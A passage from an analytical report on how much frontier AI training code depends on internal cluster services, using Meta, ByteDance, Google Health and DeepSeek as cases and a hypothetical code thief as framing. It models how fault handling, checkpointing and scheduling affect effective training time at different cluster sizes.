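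The flight recorder comes with PyTorch, so a thief could download it, and the stolen repository might include the code that connects it to NCCLX. The tools that act on the recorder's information are more likely to be outside that repository. MAST and the services beneath it, which restarted the training job, run separately from the training program.

### OPT-175B on rented machines

Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, between November 2021 and January 2022. *OPT* (2022), the paper on the model, reports that training used 992 NVIDIA A100 GPUs and that over two months, hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts and the replacement of more than 100 machines. For a manual restart, engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. The team estimated that at least 70 more restarts had happened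 automatically, because the number of machines removed was much higher than the number of manual restarts.

These machines belonged to an outside company, which the 114-page public logbook calls only "CSP", short for cloud service provider. *OPT-175B*, a page on Glenn K. Lockwood's website, identifies the company as Microsoft Azure from the names of the team's tools. An earlier logbook lists the same tools with "azure" where the later one has "cloud", including one called fixmyazure. Microsoft Azure's *Meta selects Azure as strategic cloud provider to advance AI innovation* confirms that Meta used Azure virtual machines to train the model.

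Slurm, a public scheduler common on scientific computers, did the job that MAST later did for Llama 3. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of university course notes that quotes the logbook, describes operators changing a job's list of machines with Slurm commands and marking suspect machines as unavailable. Entries include "We need to swap out 68" and a note that somebody had replaced two machines through the cloud provider's web page. The team spent large parts of the day watching graphs in TensorBoard, a public monitoring tool, and used them to decide when to pause, restart or change a setting. References to "blobs", Azure's term for stored files, suggest that the team used rented storage instead of Tectonic.

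The Llama 3 team had a scheduler, storage, checkpoints and monitoring, and some restarts were automatic. It seems to have lacked a service that could reliably find a bad machine, remove it and bring in a healthy one without an engineer. Engineers did that work themselves, and the team finished the model.

The Llama 3 training run lasted 56 or 63 days, depending on the source, but Lockwood estimates that the computation required only about 33. Lockwood divided the total arithmetic by the speed of the GPUs to get this figure. On that basis, the job was making progress between 51.7% and 58.9% of the time. These percentages are probably too low, because Lockwood used the highest speed the team reported and the average must have been lower.

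The logbook puts the price of idle machines at $2,500 an hour. If that covers the whole cluster, the waste can be expressed in money. At 90% effective training time, 33 days of computation would have taken about 37 days. The remaining 26 of the 63 days cost

26 × 24 × $2,500 ≈ $1.6 million.

A state or a large company could easily pay that. Weak services would make training a model of this size more expensive and difficult for a thief, but they wouldn't prevent it.

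Meta's services explain at most part of the difference between OPT-175B and Llama 3. The later run used newer chips and benefited from more than two years of experience. Its training was also more stable. OPT-175B's loss (its measure of error) repeatedly spiked, and engineers had to lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) and go back to an earlier checkpoint. Llama 3 needed no such interventions. Some of OPT-175B's lost time therefore came from its training recipe, which better cluster services would not have fixed. The two papers also count different things, and a "manual restart" in the OPT-175B paper might not have qualified as "significant manual intervention" in the Llama 3 paper.

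The OPT team's hardware seems to have been less reliable too. Its run restarted at least 105 times in 63 days on 992 GPUs, which is about 3.5 times Llama 3's rate per GPU per day. A thief who rents machines, or buys whatever is available, might see a failure rate closer to the OPT team's than to that of Meta's production clusters.

### How much compute weak services waste

A simple model can separate the effect of services from these other differences. Suppose interruptions arrive at random, on average once every M minutes. The program trains for t minutes, pauses for d minutes to save a checkpoint, and repeats. After an interruption, it takes R minutes to recover, then redoes the training it had done since the last checkpoint.

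Saving too often wastes time on pauses, and saving too rarely wastes more work at each failure. The pauses take up roughly d/t of the time. An interruption destroys about half an interval of work on average, which costs roughly t/(2M). The sum of the two is smallest when

t = √(2dM).

To keep t minutes of progress, the program has to get through t + d minutes without an interruption. On average it fails e^((t+d)/M) − 1 times before it succeeds, and all the attempts together take M minutes times that number. Each failure also adds a recovery, which lasts M·(e^(R/M) − 1) minutes on average. This is slightly more than R, because a new failure can interrupt the recovery. Adding attempts and recoveries gives the total time needed for t minutes of progress, so

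effective training time = t / [M·e^(R/M)·(e^((t+d)/M) − 1)].

Unplanned interruptions in the Llama 3 run came every 186 minutes on average (M). Meta hasn't published the pause for each save (d) or the recovery time (R), so both have to be assumed. If d is half a minute and R is 5 minutes, the program should save about every 14 minutes, and effective training time is 90%. This roughly matches Meta's result, but other combinations of d and R would match it as well. Counting the planned interruptions would lower M to 167 minutes and barely change the answer.

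Now suppose that a thief runs the same job with slower storage and recovery, so that saving takes 10 minutes and recovery takes an hour. These are assumptions too. Effective training time falls to 51%, and the run takes

0.90 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 1.8 times as long.

The training Meta did in 54 days would take the thief about 95. Slow storage and slow recovery contribute about equally to the delay. The share of time spent on useful training would be 69% with 10-minute saves and 5-minute recoveries, and 67% with half-minute saves and hour-long recoveries.

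The same weak services do much less harm on a small cluster. If the failure rate is proportional to the number of GPUs, a job on 1,024 GPUs is interrupted only about every 50 hours. The table shows the results of both sets of assumptions for clusters of different sizes.

| GPUs | Average time between interruptions | Effective training time with fast services (d = 0.5, R = 5) | Effective training time with slow services (d = 10, R = 60) |
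|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 50 hours | 98% | 90% |
| 4,096 | 12 hours | 96% | 78% |
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 90% | 51% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 70% | 5% |

With slow services, a job on 1,024 GPUs has about the same percentage of effective training time as a job on 16,384 GPUs with fast ones. A thief who tested the stolen code on 1,024 GPUs would see 90% effective training time and might conclude that the code needed no further work. At 100,000 GPUs, slow services would leave the job recovering or repeating work almost all the time, and it would make less progress than the same job on 16,384 GPUs, with six times as many chips. Soft dependencies therefore grow with scale, and a missing service that only wastes time on a small cluster makes a large enough run impractical.

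Two smaller runs are consistent with this. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a 65-billion-parameter model on 480 GPUs with hardware trouble almost every week. The team kept four spare machines, swapped one in after each failure and relaunched from the latest checkpoint, which doesn't require MAST at one failure a week. On the Korean cluster that trained Solar Open, the median downtime was 1.9 hours even with automatic retries, but there were only 14 downtimes in 55 days. Recoveries of that length would take up about 2% of the time at that failure rate and about 46% at Llama 3's.

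Among other simplifications, the model assumes that failures are independent, but a few bad machines often cause many of them, so removing those machines would help more than the formula implies. The model also assumes that one broken GPU stops the whole job, though newer training code may be able to continue without it. The figures for 100,000 GPUs are the least reliable because they are furthest from any published record.

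As a rough check, OPT-175B's training run had about 105 restarts in 63 days, or one every 14 hours. At that rate, with the slow services assumed above, the formula gives 80% effective training time, well above the 52% to 59% estimated for the run. Either recovery often took the team much longer than an hour, or much of the loss came from slower computation and unstable training. If slow recovery was the reason, an hour is too optimistic an assumption for a thief still learning how the code works.

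### PyTorch inside and outside Meta

Meta's use of PyTorch shows how a company can limit where a large codebase depends on its internal services. Meta's engineers and outsiders work on the same framework, but the version that runs at Meta has to connect to the company's own logging and configuration systems. Many of these connections go through one short PyTorch file, `_utils_internal.py`. According to a comment at the top, the file collects behaviour that can be replaced, and Facebook's build environment uses an equivalent file instead.

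The public file consists mostly of placeholder functions. One accepts four pieces of information about a model export and discards them. Another, which prepares the environment for running several processes, does nothing. According to a comment in PyTorch, a third sends events to Scuba, an internal Meta system where engineers can look them up. The rest of the framework calls these functions in the same way whichever version of the file is present.

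This removes most of the difficulty for a thief. A stolen internal copy of PyTorch would contain Meta's version of the file, with calls to systems that can't be reached from outside the company. The thief could replace that file, perhaps within minutes, with the public version, which is 138 lines long in one release, and the calls would become harmless.

The swap would change the program's behavior in one respect. Meta uses a system of live switches called JustKnobs to turn features off in running software without releasing new code. In the public version, the function that checks a switch returns a fixed answer, and "we always have everything turned on all the time", according to a comment in PyTorch. A related function checks the program's settings first, then the machine's environment variables, and finally JustKnobs inside Meta or a default outside it.

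The source code doesn't include Meta's settings for those switches. If Meta had used JustKnobs to turn off a feature that caused problems on large jobs, a thief with the public file would run with the feature on and might hit the same problems without knowing why. The thief could change the setting, but finding it could take days.

Live configuration also let Meta's engineers switch on detailed tracing during the Llama 3 run without releasing new code or restarting the job. A thief without such a system might have to stop the job to change what it records. If recovery took an hour, each attempt to investigate a problem on 16,384 GPUs would then use up more than 16,000 GPU-hours.

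PyTorch is a favourable example of code kept separate from internal services, because Meta has had to make it work for outsiders for years. Meta had no such reason to separate its own training programs from MAST or Tectonic. Those programs may call internal services in many places, but the number can't be determined from the public PyTorch file.

### Beyond 100,000 GPUs

Meta has since moved to much larger clusters, where its communication library matters more. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes a version of NCCLX for clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs, which Meta evaluated on Llama 4. At this size, communication methods that work on smaller clusters limit training because so many GPUs must exchange results in step and messages take longer to arrive.

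Meta has since published the code for NCCLX. Someone who stole the Llama 3 training code in 2024 would have had to steal NCCLX too or do without it, but a thief today can download it. The thief would still have to configure it for a different network and tune it without the people who built Meta's network, but would not have to write a replacement.

Meta now also runs single training jobs across several buildings, at sites with hundreds of thousands of GPUs. The links between buildings add another level to the network, so the scheduler and the training code must be coordinated even more closely on which GPUs do what. A thief would have to reproduce this whole arrangement only to train at Meta's scale. A thief with a smaller cluster in one building would instead have to find and change the code that assumes several buildings.

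## ByteDance: automated fault detection and monitoring

Automation handled nearly all the interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run, but Meta has published little about how its software found the broken machines. ByteDance has published much more. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin et al., 2024) describes how the company trained models on more than 10,000 GPUs in 2023. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) describes a later system, ByteRobust, which automated much of the work that engineers still did by hand in MegaScale.

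In MegaScale, a small program on each machine regularly sent a message, called a heartbeat, to a central driver. The heartbeat contained the state of the training processes, their error logs and the amount of network traffic. If a process reported an error, or if heartbeats or traffic stopped, the driver paused the job and started a self-test on every machine. It then replaced the machines that failed the test and resumed from the latest checkpoint. If traffic only fell or fluctuated, the driver alerted an engineer to investigate.

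One MegaScale run restarted over 100 times in several weeks. The system found and fixed more than 90% of the faults automatically, and effective training time stayed above 90%. Engineers handled the remaining faults with special tools, one of which made each GPU process record what it was doing when communication timed out. Frozen machines recorded nothing, so engineers found them by looking for missing records.

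### The failures ByteDance counted

Wan and colleagues counted incidents over three months in 778,135 training jobs, most of them presumably far smaller than a frontier run.

| Kind of incident | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit failures, which produce an error message or exit code | 39,687 | 71.7% |
| Hangs | 5,506 | 9.9% |
| Slowdowns | 442 | 0.8% |
| Invalid numbers in the results | 148 | 0.3% |
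| Restarts by engineers to change code or data | 9,582 | 17.3% |

Half of the explicit failures were errors from CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming GPUs. Elsewhere the paper gives slightly lower totals, 38,236 explicit failures and 5,948 without a clear error, possibly because these totals include only the incidents ByteRobust identified automatically.

The rarer kinds of failure can take far longer to diagnose. ByteDance could usually detect an explicit failure in about a minute and locate it in 2 to 15 minutes. One hang took engineers more than an hour and a half to diagnose, and one GPU that silently computed wrong values took over eight hours of testing to find.

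The same symptom can also have different causes. In one month, jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs had 62 illegal memory accesses, 21 caused by the infrastructure and 41 by the engineers' own code. A thief unfamiliar with both the cluster and the code would find it harder to tell which was at fault.

### When a machine crashes

ByteRobust checks network equipment every 30 seconds, GPUs every 10 seconds and the operating system every 2 seconds. Without these checks, many faults would go unnoticed until PyTorch's communication timed out after about 10 minutes. If a check clearly points to one machine, for example because a GPU has disappeared, a central controller stops the job and removes that machine without further tests. Network links often recover on their own, so the controller waits for repeated alerts, such as two within five minutes, before acting.

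If a job crashes for no obvious reason, the controller checks possible causes one at a time. For a communication error, it first runs NVIDIA's diagnostic program, then tests the connections inside each machine and between neighbouring machines. If everything passes, it treats the fault as temporary and restarts the job unchanged. If the job fails again, it returns to the previous version of the code, in case a recent change caused the crash. If that doesn't help either, it starts a slow search for a machine that computes wrong values.

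Simple responses often resolved failures. Across 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs, removing a machine that had failed a live check resolved 32.5% of failures, restarting without changes resolved 22.7%, and reverting to older code resolved 9.2%. Only 1.2% required the slow search.

Rolling back to older code works at ByteDance because the older version has already run on the same cluster. A thief would initially have no version that had run on their own cluster. An early crash could come from the new hardware, the thief's changes or the original code, and undoing the latest change would not show which was the cause.

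### When a job hangs or slows down

A hung job may produce no error message until communication times out, which can take 30 or 60 minutes. If network traffic stays at zero for 10 minutes, ByteRobust records which functions each process is executing, including the processes that load data and save checkpoints, and groups identical records. It treats the largest groups as healthy and looks for what the outliers have in common.

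Training code often divides a model into stages and runs them on a chain of machines, so one frozen machine can stop the others in its chain at different points from the rest of the cluster. In an example with 16 machines, the outliers are all in the chain of machines 12 to 15. ByteRobust removes all four without identifying which one is broken.

This means deliberately removing healthy machines. On a 9,600-GPU job, a chain might contain eight machines, of which only one or two are usually faulty. Removing the healthy ones wastes little GPU time compared with leaving the whole cluster idle. If 9,600 GPUs waited an hour and a half for a diagnosis, they would waste 14,400 GPU-hours, as much as six healthy eight-GPU machines sitting unused for 12.5 days. After one hang, ByteRobust replaced six machines and resumed training, while background tests took several days to find defective GPU cores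 in two of them.

ByteRobust handles slow jobs in a similar way. It compares the processes every 10 seconds for five rounds, marks the group with the most outliers each time, and removes the group with the most marks. *SCOUT* cites a five-month production trace in which slow workers affected 42.5% of jobs and wasted 10.4% of GPU-hours.

ByteDance found in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) that slow workers don't always have faulty hardware. In MegaScale, about 0.5% of machines were substantially slower than the rest, but training also lost speed because some processes paused at irregular times, for instance to clear unused memory. Engineers fixed the irregular pauses by changing the code. A thief who copied the corrected code would benefit without having to find the cause.

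### When a machine computes wrong values

When a GPU silently returns wrong results, other GPUs combine them with their own, which spreads the corruption and hides its source. ByteRobust looks for invalid numbers and for fivefold jumps in the model's error or the size of its updates. If it finds invalid numbers and the standard hardware tests find nothing, each machine runs one training step of a small reference model with fixed weights and input. ByteRobust removes any machine whose output doesn't exactly match the correct result.

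If this test finds nothing, and neither a restart nor older code helps, ByteRobust runs a reduced version of the job on groups of machines in two rounds. For example, suppose 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, are split into six groups of four consecutive machines in the first round, and the group with machines 12 to 15 fails. The second round groups the machines by their remainder after division by six, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 is in both failing groups. Even with these methods, resolving a case of invalid numbers took 71 minutes on average.

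The search works only if the fault reappears during the tests. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Some gave a wrong result every time engineers repeated the workload that had exposed them, while others did so about once in 100 million repeats. Standard synthetic tests missed more than 60% of defective GPUs. Testing before deployment caught only a quarter of the faults, and 40% appeared after about a year of use.

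ByteDance's newer system, SDCHunter, splits the cluster in two, runs the same job on the same data in each half and compares the results. Training can resume within an hour without the suspect machines, and engineers identify the exact GPU later. SDCHunter has handled 40 incidents. The comparison requires training code that produces identical results every time. ByteDance achieved this by fixing the random seeds, the order of communication and the GPU routines, with no measurable loss of speed. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also uses exact comparison to debug training at ByteDance. A thief would probably get the code that makes training repeatable, but might not get SDCHunter.

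### Spare machines and nearby checkpoints

ByteRobust keeps a few spare machines ready, with the software installed and the health checks done, which saves several minutes at each replacement. It uses past records to estimate how often machines fail, then sets aside enough spares to cover simultaneous failures an estimated 99% of the time. For a job on 1,024 machines, this came to four spares.

ByteRobust also copies each GPU's share of the training state into another machine's memory during gaps in the network traffic. The second machine is outside the groups that ByteRobust might remove together, so removing a whole group doesn't destroy both copies. A restarted job can then load its state from nearby machines instead of waiting for remote storage.

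Saving after every training step reduced training speed by less than 1%. In the same test, conventional saves, which stop the GPUs during writing, reduced it by more than half, though few teams would use them after every step. Keeping copies nearby could make a thief less dependent on fast distributed storage like Meta's.

When engineers change the code but keep the same machines, ByteRobust updates the program in place. On 1,024 machines, this took 65 seconds, while sending the job back through the scheduler took 768 seconds. A thief who is still debugging the code might want to rebuild this feature early.

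### What the 97% figure measures

Wan and colleagues report an effective training time of up to 97% for a model with more than 70 billion parameters, trained for three months on 9,600 GPUs. They measure it cumulatively from the start of the run. It later fell slightly, when new code for long texts failed several times and the hardware became less reliable.

There is no comparable run without ByteRobust, so it is unclear how much of the 97% is due to the system. Wan and colleagues compare individual parts with older methods. For example, ByteRobust resolved CUDA errors in 93 seconds on average, while conventional stress tests took 518 seconds. MegaScale's figure of over 90% is not directly comparable, because that run used a different model and older GPUs, and Jiang and colleagues calculated the figure differently, by multiplying the number of training steps by the time per step and dividing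 by total time.

ByteRobust resolved 175 incidents in the three-month run, about one every 12 hours: 128 explicit failures, 27 failures without a clear error and 20 code or data changes. If 3% of the time was lost, the average loss was about 22 minutes per incident. The count doesn't list unchanged restarts separately, so there may have been more incidents with a smaller average loss. Llama 3's training was interrupted every 2.8 hours on 1.7 times as many GPUs, so a lower failure rate may explain part of ByteDance's better result.

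Engineers also made the code 1.25 times as fast during the same run, a gain that effective training time doesn't measure. In a one-month run of a different kind of model, they made it 1.58 times as fast. Someone who copied the repository at the start of either run would miss these improvements, which could slow training more than having MegaScale's fault handling instead of ByteRobust's.

### What a stolen repository would contain

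The main parts of ByteRobust total about 40,000 lines of code. The controller has 20,000, the program that analyses hung and slow jobs has 12,000, the program that runs beside each training job has 5,000, and the checkpointing code has 3,000. The controller runs outside the training job, so someone who took only the training directories would probably get the checkpointing code but not the controller. A copy of a company-wide monorepo could include all four parts.

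The controller uses ByteDance's internal scheduler and an internal database, so it would not run elsewhere without changes. But it builds on Kubernetes, and an engineer could replace the internal database with the public one that Kubernetes normally uses. Many of the diagnostic tools are also public, including PyTorch's flight recorder.

The training code also contains solutions to problems that appear only at scale. With the public framework that MegaScale builds on, setting up communication between 2,048 GPUs took 1,047 seconds. ByteDance's engineers cut this to under 5 seconds by replacing a slow component and removing unnecessary waits. A thief would get the faster version without studying the problem.

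Operating history is harder to steal along with the code, and much of it would be useless on another cluster. The code may contain the formula for choosing the number of spare machines, but the formula needs a failure rate. To cover 99% of days, a job on 1,024 machines needs four spares if 0.1% of machines fail each day and 11 if 0.5% fail (both rates are invented). A thief who used ByteDance's failure rate for less reliable machines would often run out of spares.

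The same is true of many thresholds, such as the temperature or packet loss at which ByteRobust raises an alarm. The code probably contains these values, but ByteDance chose them for its own equipment. The repository also wouldn't supply the spare machines themselves, or staff who can test suspect hardware for days and arrange repairs.

### How long this layer would take to rebuild

Fault detection may be the slowest service to rebuild, because engineers learn its rules from failures that occur mainly on large clusters. *RobustRL* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) puts machine-caused interruptions at more than 3,000 a week on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. At the same rate per GPU, a thief with 1,024 GPUs would need almost two years to see as many as occur on that cluster in a week. Silent errors are much rarer. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* reports 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours,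 which would mean about one every 79 days on 1,024 GPUs.

However, a thief doesn't have to rediscover everything ByteDance learned, because the papers give the main signals, the order of the tests, several thresholds and the methods for isolating faulty machines. ByteDance also seems to have built its system fairly quickly. MegaScale describes the company's clusters as of September 2023, and ByteRobust had been in use for more than a year by October 2025, so its first version may have followed within about a year, although it probably improved after that.

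Chen and colleagues found that even ByteDance's own rules work poorly for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and then learns from scores. GPUs can sit idle while the model waits for a tool, and ByteRobust may mistake this for a fault. In a test on 256 GPUs with deliberate failures, a replacement system kept effective training time above 80%, compared with 60% for ByteRobust. Part of the gain came from restarting only the failed component. *SCOUT*, written and released by one independent researcher, avoids fixed health thresholds by comparing GPUs that should be doing the same work.

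A thief could also begin with something closer to MegaScale, which needed only heartbeats, self-tests and automatic restarts to handle most faults. If its 90% and ByteRobust's 97% were directly comparable, the simpler system would make a run

0.97 ÷ 0.90 = 1.08 times as long.

An experienced team could probably build the simpler version in months, though nobody seems to have published a timed attempt. Fault detection as a whole therefore doesn't look like it would delay a team by several years.

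Building reliable detection of wrong values could take longer, and the 8% estimate doesn't include the damage from values that go undetected. A defective GPU can corrupt the model and its checkpoints while training appears to continue normally. Zheng and colleagues report that ByteDance's engineers often spent days or weeks looking for software bugs before they suspected the hardware. A thief who had just changed somebody else's code would have even more reason to blame the software.

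## Google Health and DeepSeek: two decisions not to release code

The medical research group Google Health and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek have both said they withheld code partly because it depended on internal systems. These statements come from people who knew what the code relied on, while outsiders can only infer this from descriptions of surrounding services. But both companies had other reasons to keep the code private, and preparing code for public release is different work from getting it to run on one cluster.

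### Google Health's breast-cancer system

In January 2020, McKinney and colleagues at Google Health described in *Nature* a system for detecting breast cancer in mammograms. It combined three models, called the breast, lesion and case models. According to VentureBeat, Google trained the system on more than 90,000 images and said it outperformed radiologists.

The Google Health team did not publish the training code, saying that release was infeasible because the code had "a large number of dependencies on internal tooling, infrastructure and hardware". It also said the written methods were detailed enough to "support replication with non-proprietary libraries". If both claims were right, outsiders could have trained the same models with public software, and only Google's implementation of the method depended on its internal systems.

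The models used TensorFlow, Google's public successor to DistBelief. According to the team, the program written on top of it was still not portable.

Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, disputed both claims. They checked whether Google's paper gave six basic training settings for each of the three models. Of the 18 entries, two did not apply, eight were missing and one was unclear. The paper did not give the learning rate or training length for the lesion and case models. It also omitted the settings for the random changes that Google made to training images, which can affect a model's performance considerably.

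An outsider could guess the missing values and test them, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Four of the lesion model's settings were missing. If each had five plausible values (an invented number), there would be 625 combinations. Engineers would not try them all. Someone with the training code would probably not have to guess, because a program needs these values to run.

The critics pointed to public tools that record or package the software a program needs, such as Conda, which installs specified versions of libraries, and Docker, which puts a program and its libraries into a container. The critics also named Code Ocean, Gigantum and Colaboratory as ways to share a computing environment. If Google's internal tools were too difficult to package, they wrote, the team could have released the code and documentation without those tools, along with small artificial examples showing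 how to process new data.

A container would have solved only part of the problem. It can hold an internal library, but not the scheduler or storage servers that the library contacts, and it can't supply Google's chips. Google would also have had to publish the internal library. The critics' fallback was for Google to publish code that might not run. Readers could still have looked up the missing settings in it, and a thief could do the same with stolen code that didn't run.

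### What Google said the remaining code did

McKinney and colleagues replied in the same issue of *Nature* and supplied the missing settings in an addendum. They wrote that most of their work built on code Google had already released, including two image-recognition model designs, a library for altering training images and a toolkit for detecting objects in images. Much of the remaining code moved data in and out of the program or coordinated training across Google's clusters. They considered this code "of scant scientific value" and of limited use to outsiders.

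The reply is more useful than the original statement because it identifies what the dependent code did. The code most likely to fail outside Google read data and launched the job, and it contained little of the method. Someone who stole the repository would have had to write a new data reader and launch program, then connect them to libraries that anyone could download.

Outside researchers might not have needed to replace the coordination between machines. The lesion and case models were trained on batches of four and two examples, respectively. If those are total batch sizes rather than per-chip counts, a single machine could probably have trained both models, though perhaps slowly. Frontier models are too large to train on one machine, so the Google Health case probably understates how hard frontier code would be to move.

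The reply also made weaker claims than the paper. The paper had called release infeasible, while the reply argued that it would be of little use. The paper had also promised enough detail for replication, but the reply said that skilled researchers should be able to "learn from and expand upon our approach".

Google had further reasons for not releasing the trained models. Regulators might treat them as a medical device, liability was unsettled, and the models might reveal something about the patients in the training data. Google also gave a commercial reason in its reply, that medical technology has to remain "a sustainable venture". None of these reasons would stop a thief from running the training code.

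### Whether anyone reproduced the system

Nobody seems to have published an independent reproduction. *Meta-repository of screening mammography classifiers* (Stadnick, Witowski and colleagues, 2021) mentions that the study had been called unreproducible, but it cites the critics for this, not a failed attempt of its own. A later study used a variant of Google's system that, according to the supplement *Online Resource 1*, left out the breast model to simplify deployment and used a different definition of cancer in training. The variant could have come from Google's own code, so it is not evidence that outsiders rebuilt the system from the written description.

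Stadnick's team did show that the critics' packaging tools work for code with public dependencies. They put five other breast-cancer models into Docker containers, each with the libraries, settings and learned weights it needed, and tested them on seven sets of images. But they only ran models that were already trained, so they did not need a scheduler or checkpoint storage.

Their results also show how hard it would be to tell whether a rebuild had succeeded. They scored each model by how often it rated a breast with cancer above one without, so guessing would score 0.5. One model, tested with its developers' original weights, scored 0.904 on images from the collection used to train it and 0.454 on images from a New York hospital. An outsider who rebuilt Google's system and got poor results on new images therefore could not have concluded from those results alone that the rebuild was faulty.

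Access to the training images was another obstacle. Researchers could apply for the British set, which Google had helped fund, but Google had no right to share the American one. Studies from outside Google are often hard to reproduce too. Stadnick and colleagues cite an attempt to reproduce 255 studies that succeeded for 162 (63.5%), and attribute the failures mostly to missing technical details and unpublished code.

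The lack of a reproduction is weak evidence about whether the training code depends on internal cluster services, because the people who might have tried had a description, public libraries and some of the data, but not the code. A thief would have the code but would need the data and a cluster to run it on.

### DeepSeek's inference engine

In April 2025, DeepSeek (2025) published *The Path to Open-Sourcing the DeepSeek Inference Engine*. An inference engine is the software that runs a finished model to answer users' requests. Unlike training code, it doesn't adjust the model or save training checkpoints, and a broken machine need not stop all the others. Its cluster tools have to distribute requests and add or remove machines as demand changes, while those for training have to keep one large computation going. DeepSeek's statement is therefore only indirect evidence about its training code,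 although the company wrote both the engine and the training code and may run them with some of the same tools.

DeepSeek gave three reasons for not releasing the engine as it was. The engine had started as an early copy of vLLM, a public inference engine, and DeepSeek had changed the code so much for its own models that others would find it hard to adapt. The engine was also "tightly coupled with our internal infrastructure", including cluster management tools, so outsiders could not easily deploy it without substantial changes. Finally, DeepSeek's small research team lacked the staff to maintain a large public project. The company decided to extract reusable parts into separate libraries and share its improvements with existing public projects.

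People could already run DeepSeek's models with public software such as vLLM, but more slowly. In a Hacker News discussion of the statement, *The path to open-sourcing the DeepSeek inference engine*, the commenter ozgune reported that vLLM had become about three times as fast on these models after adopting techniques from DeepSeek's paper. In ozgune's own tests, vLLM processed 5,000 to 12,000 tokens (pieces of text) per second, counting input and output together. DeepSeek reported 73,700 input tokens or 14,800 output tokens per second for each of its NVIDIA H800 machines. The tests differed too much for an exact comparison, but the private engine was probably several times faster.

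By December 2025, vLLM was reporting 2,200 tokens per second on each H200 GPU. For a machine with eight of them, that would be

8 × 2,200 = 17,600 tokens per second.

This is in the same range as DeepSeek's output speed, although the H200 has more memory than the H800. Outsiders appear to have made up much of the difference within a year without the original engine, helped by what DeepSeek had published about it. They were well placed to do this because they had the finished models, a working public engine and nearly 2,000 contributors.

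### What DeepSeek did release

DeepSeek published eight repositories over five days in February 2025, two months before the statement about its engine, so they show which parts the company could already separate. It had also released an older scheduling platform. The table lists the main components.

| Component | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FlashMLA | Speeds up a calculation that a model repeats as it generates text | Public since February 2025 |
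| DeepGEMM | Multiplies large tables of low-precision numbers | Public since February 2025 |
| DeepEP | Moves data between chips that hold different specialized parts of a model | Public since February 2025 |
| DualPipe | Orders the steps of training so that chips compute while data is in transit | Public since February 2025 |
| EPLB | Spreads a model's specialized parts evenly across chips | Public since February 2025 |
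| 3FS | Stores training data and checkpoints across many servers | Public since February 2025 |
| smallpond | Processes data stored in 3FS | Public since February 2025 |
| HAI Platform | Schedules jobs, handles faults and restores jobs after failures | Public by August 2024 |
| Inference engine | Serves models to users | Withheld in April 2025 |

The eighth February repository contains measurements of how well computation and communication overlap. On a sixth day, DeepSeek published a description of its inference system without the code. A July 2026 copy of the company's index of this work has no entries later than May 2025 and no complete training program, though the company may have released other code elsewhere.

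DeepGEMM is the clearest example of easily separated code. Its core is about 300 lines long, and DeepSeek advertises that it has no heavy dependencies. A program gives it two tables of numbers in a GPU's memory and gets back their product. The calculation doesn't depend on which scheduler started the program or where the numbers were stored. DeepGEMM does need a particular generation of NVIDIA GPUs, but a thief can buy or rent those.

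DeepSeek published 3FS even though it is a cluster service. 3FS combines the solid-state drives of many servers and uses network cards that can read another machine's memory directly. DeepSeek uses it to load training data and to save and reload checkpoints. In one test, 180 storage machines delivered 6.6 TiB (about 7.3 TB) per second, close to the peak speed of Meta's storage for Llama 3.

Read speed matters less for checkpoints, because a program has to write them. *Empowered, Inspired and Enabled by AI*, from High-Flyer, the investment firm that founded DeepSeek, gives figures from February 2022 for the cluster that used 3FS. The cluster read 8 TB per second and wrote 500 GB per second, a sixteenth as much, although these are usage statistics and may partly reflect what the jobs needed. 3FS was therefore in use for at least three years before its release. Nobody has said how much of that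 time, if any, went into preparing it for outsiders.

### The scheduling platform and the cluster it served

*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi et al., 2024) describes the cluster that HAI Platform managed. The cluster had 10,000 NVIDIA A100 GPUs in about 1,250 machines, plus nearly 200 storage servers. DeepSeek chose a design whose servers and network it estimated cost about half as much as those in NVIDIA's standard design. Each machine had one fast network card, compared with nine in NVIDIA's version. The company accepted that its software would have to make up for the weaker hardware.

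HFReduce, a library DeepSeek wrote, is an example of how code becomes tied to a cluster. During training, GPUs have to add up the corrections that each has calculated for the model. HFReduce does this addition on each machine's CPU while the GPUs continue computing. On DeepSeek's hardware, it was faster than NVIDIA's library, NCCL. A thief with NVIDIA's standard machines might have no use for HFReduce and could do better with NCCL.

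The training library above it had the same dependence. Its tool for training copies of a model on many GPUs used HFReduce for communication, so users had to install HFReduce first (小杞, 2022, *haiscale*). Training code that called this tool would stop at launch on a cluster without HFReduce, even if NCCL was available. An engineer could switch to PyTorch's equivalent tool, which probably means changing a few calls and checking that training behaves the same way.

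DeepSeek also adapted the scheduler to the network. To save on switches, it built the cluster as two zones with only a few links between them. HAI Platform placed jobs so that at most one pair of machines had to communicate between zones. A scheduler that ignored the zones could send much more traffic over those links and slow training, the same risk as with Meta's Llama 3 code.

HAI Platform was already public when An and colleagues wrote their paper. High-Flyer AI describes it on its code page as a training platform on which tasks take turns using GPUs. A task must save its state before giving up its GPUs, so programs written for the platform may contain code for this. Users following a reposted setup guide, *HAI Platform*, connect the platform to Kubernetes and a PostgreSQL database, both of which are free. The setup also maps the user's log folder to /high-flyer/log inside the container.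 That path includes the company's name but works anywhere because the setup creates it.

Before these releases, High-Flyer let outsiders use its software on its own cluster, so it could share the software without making it work on anyone else's machines. High-Flyer's *开始使用 hfai* (2022), a guide to getting started with the platform, says that people could apply for an account and, once approved, connect to the cluster through a private network. They could then use HFReduce and a data format designed for the cluster's structure.

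### Which parts are easiest to separate

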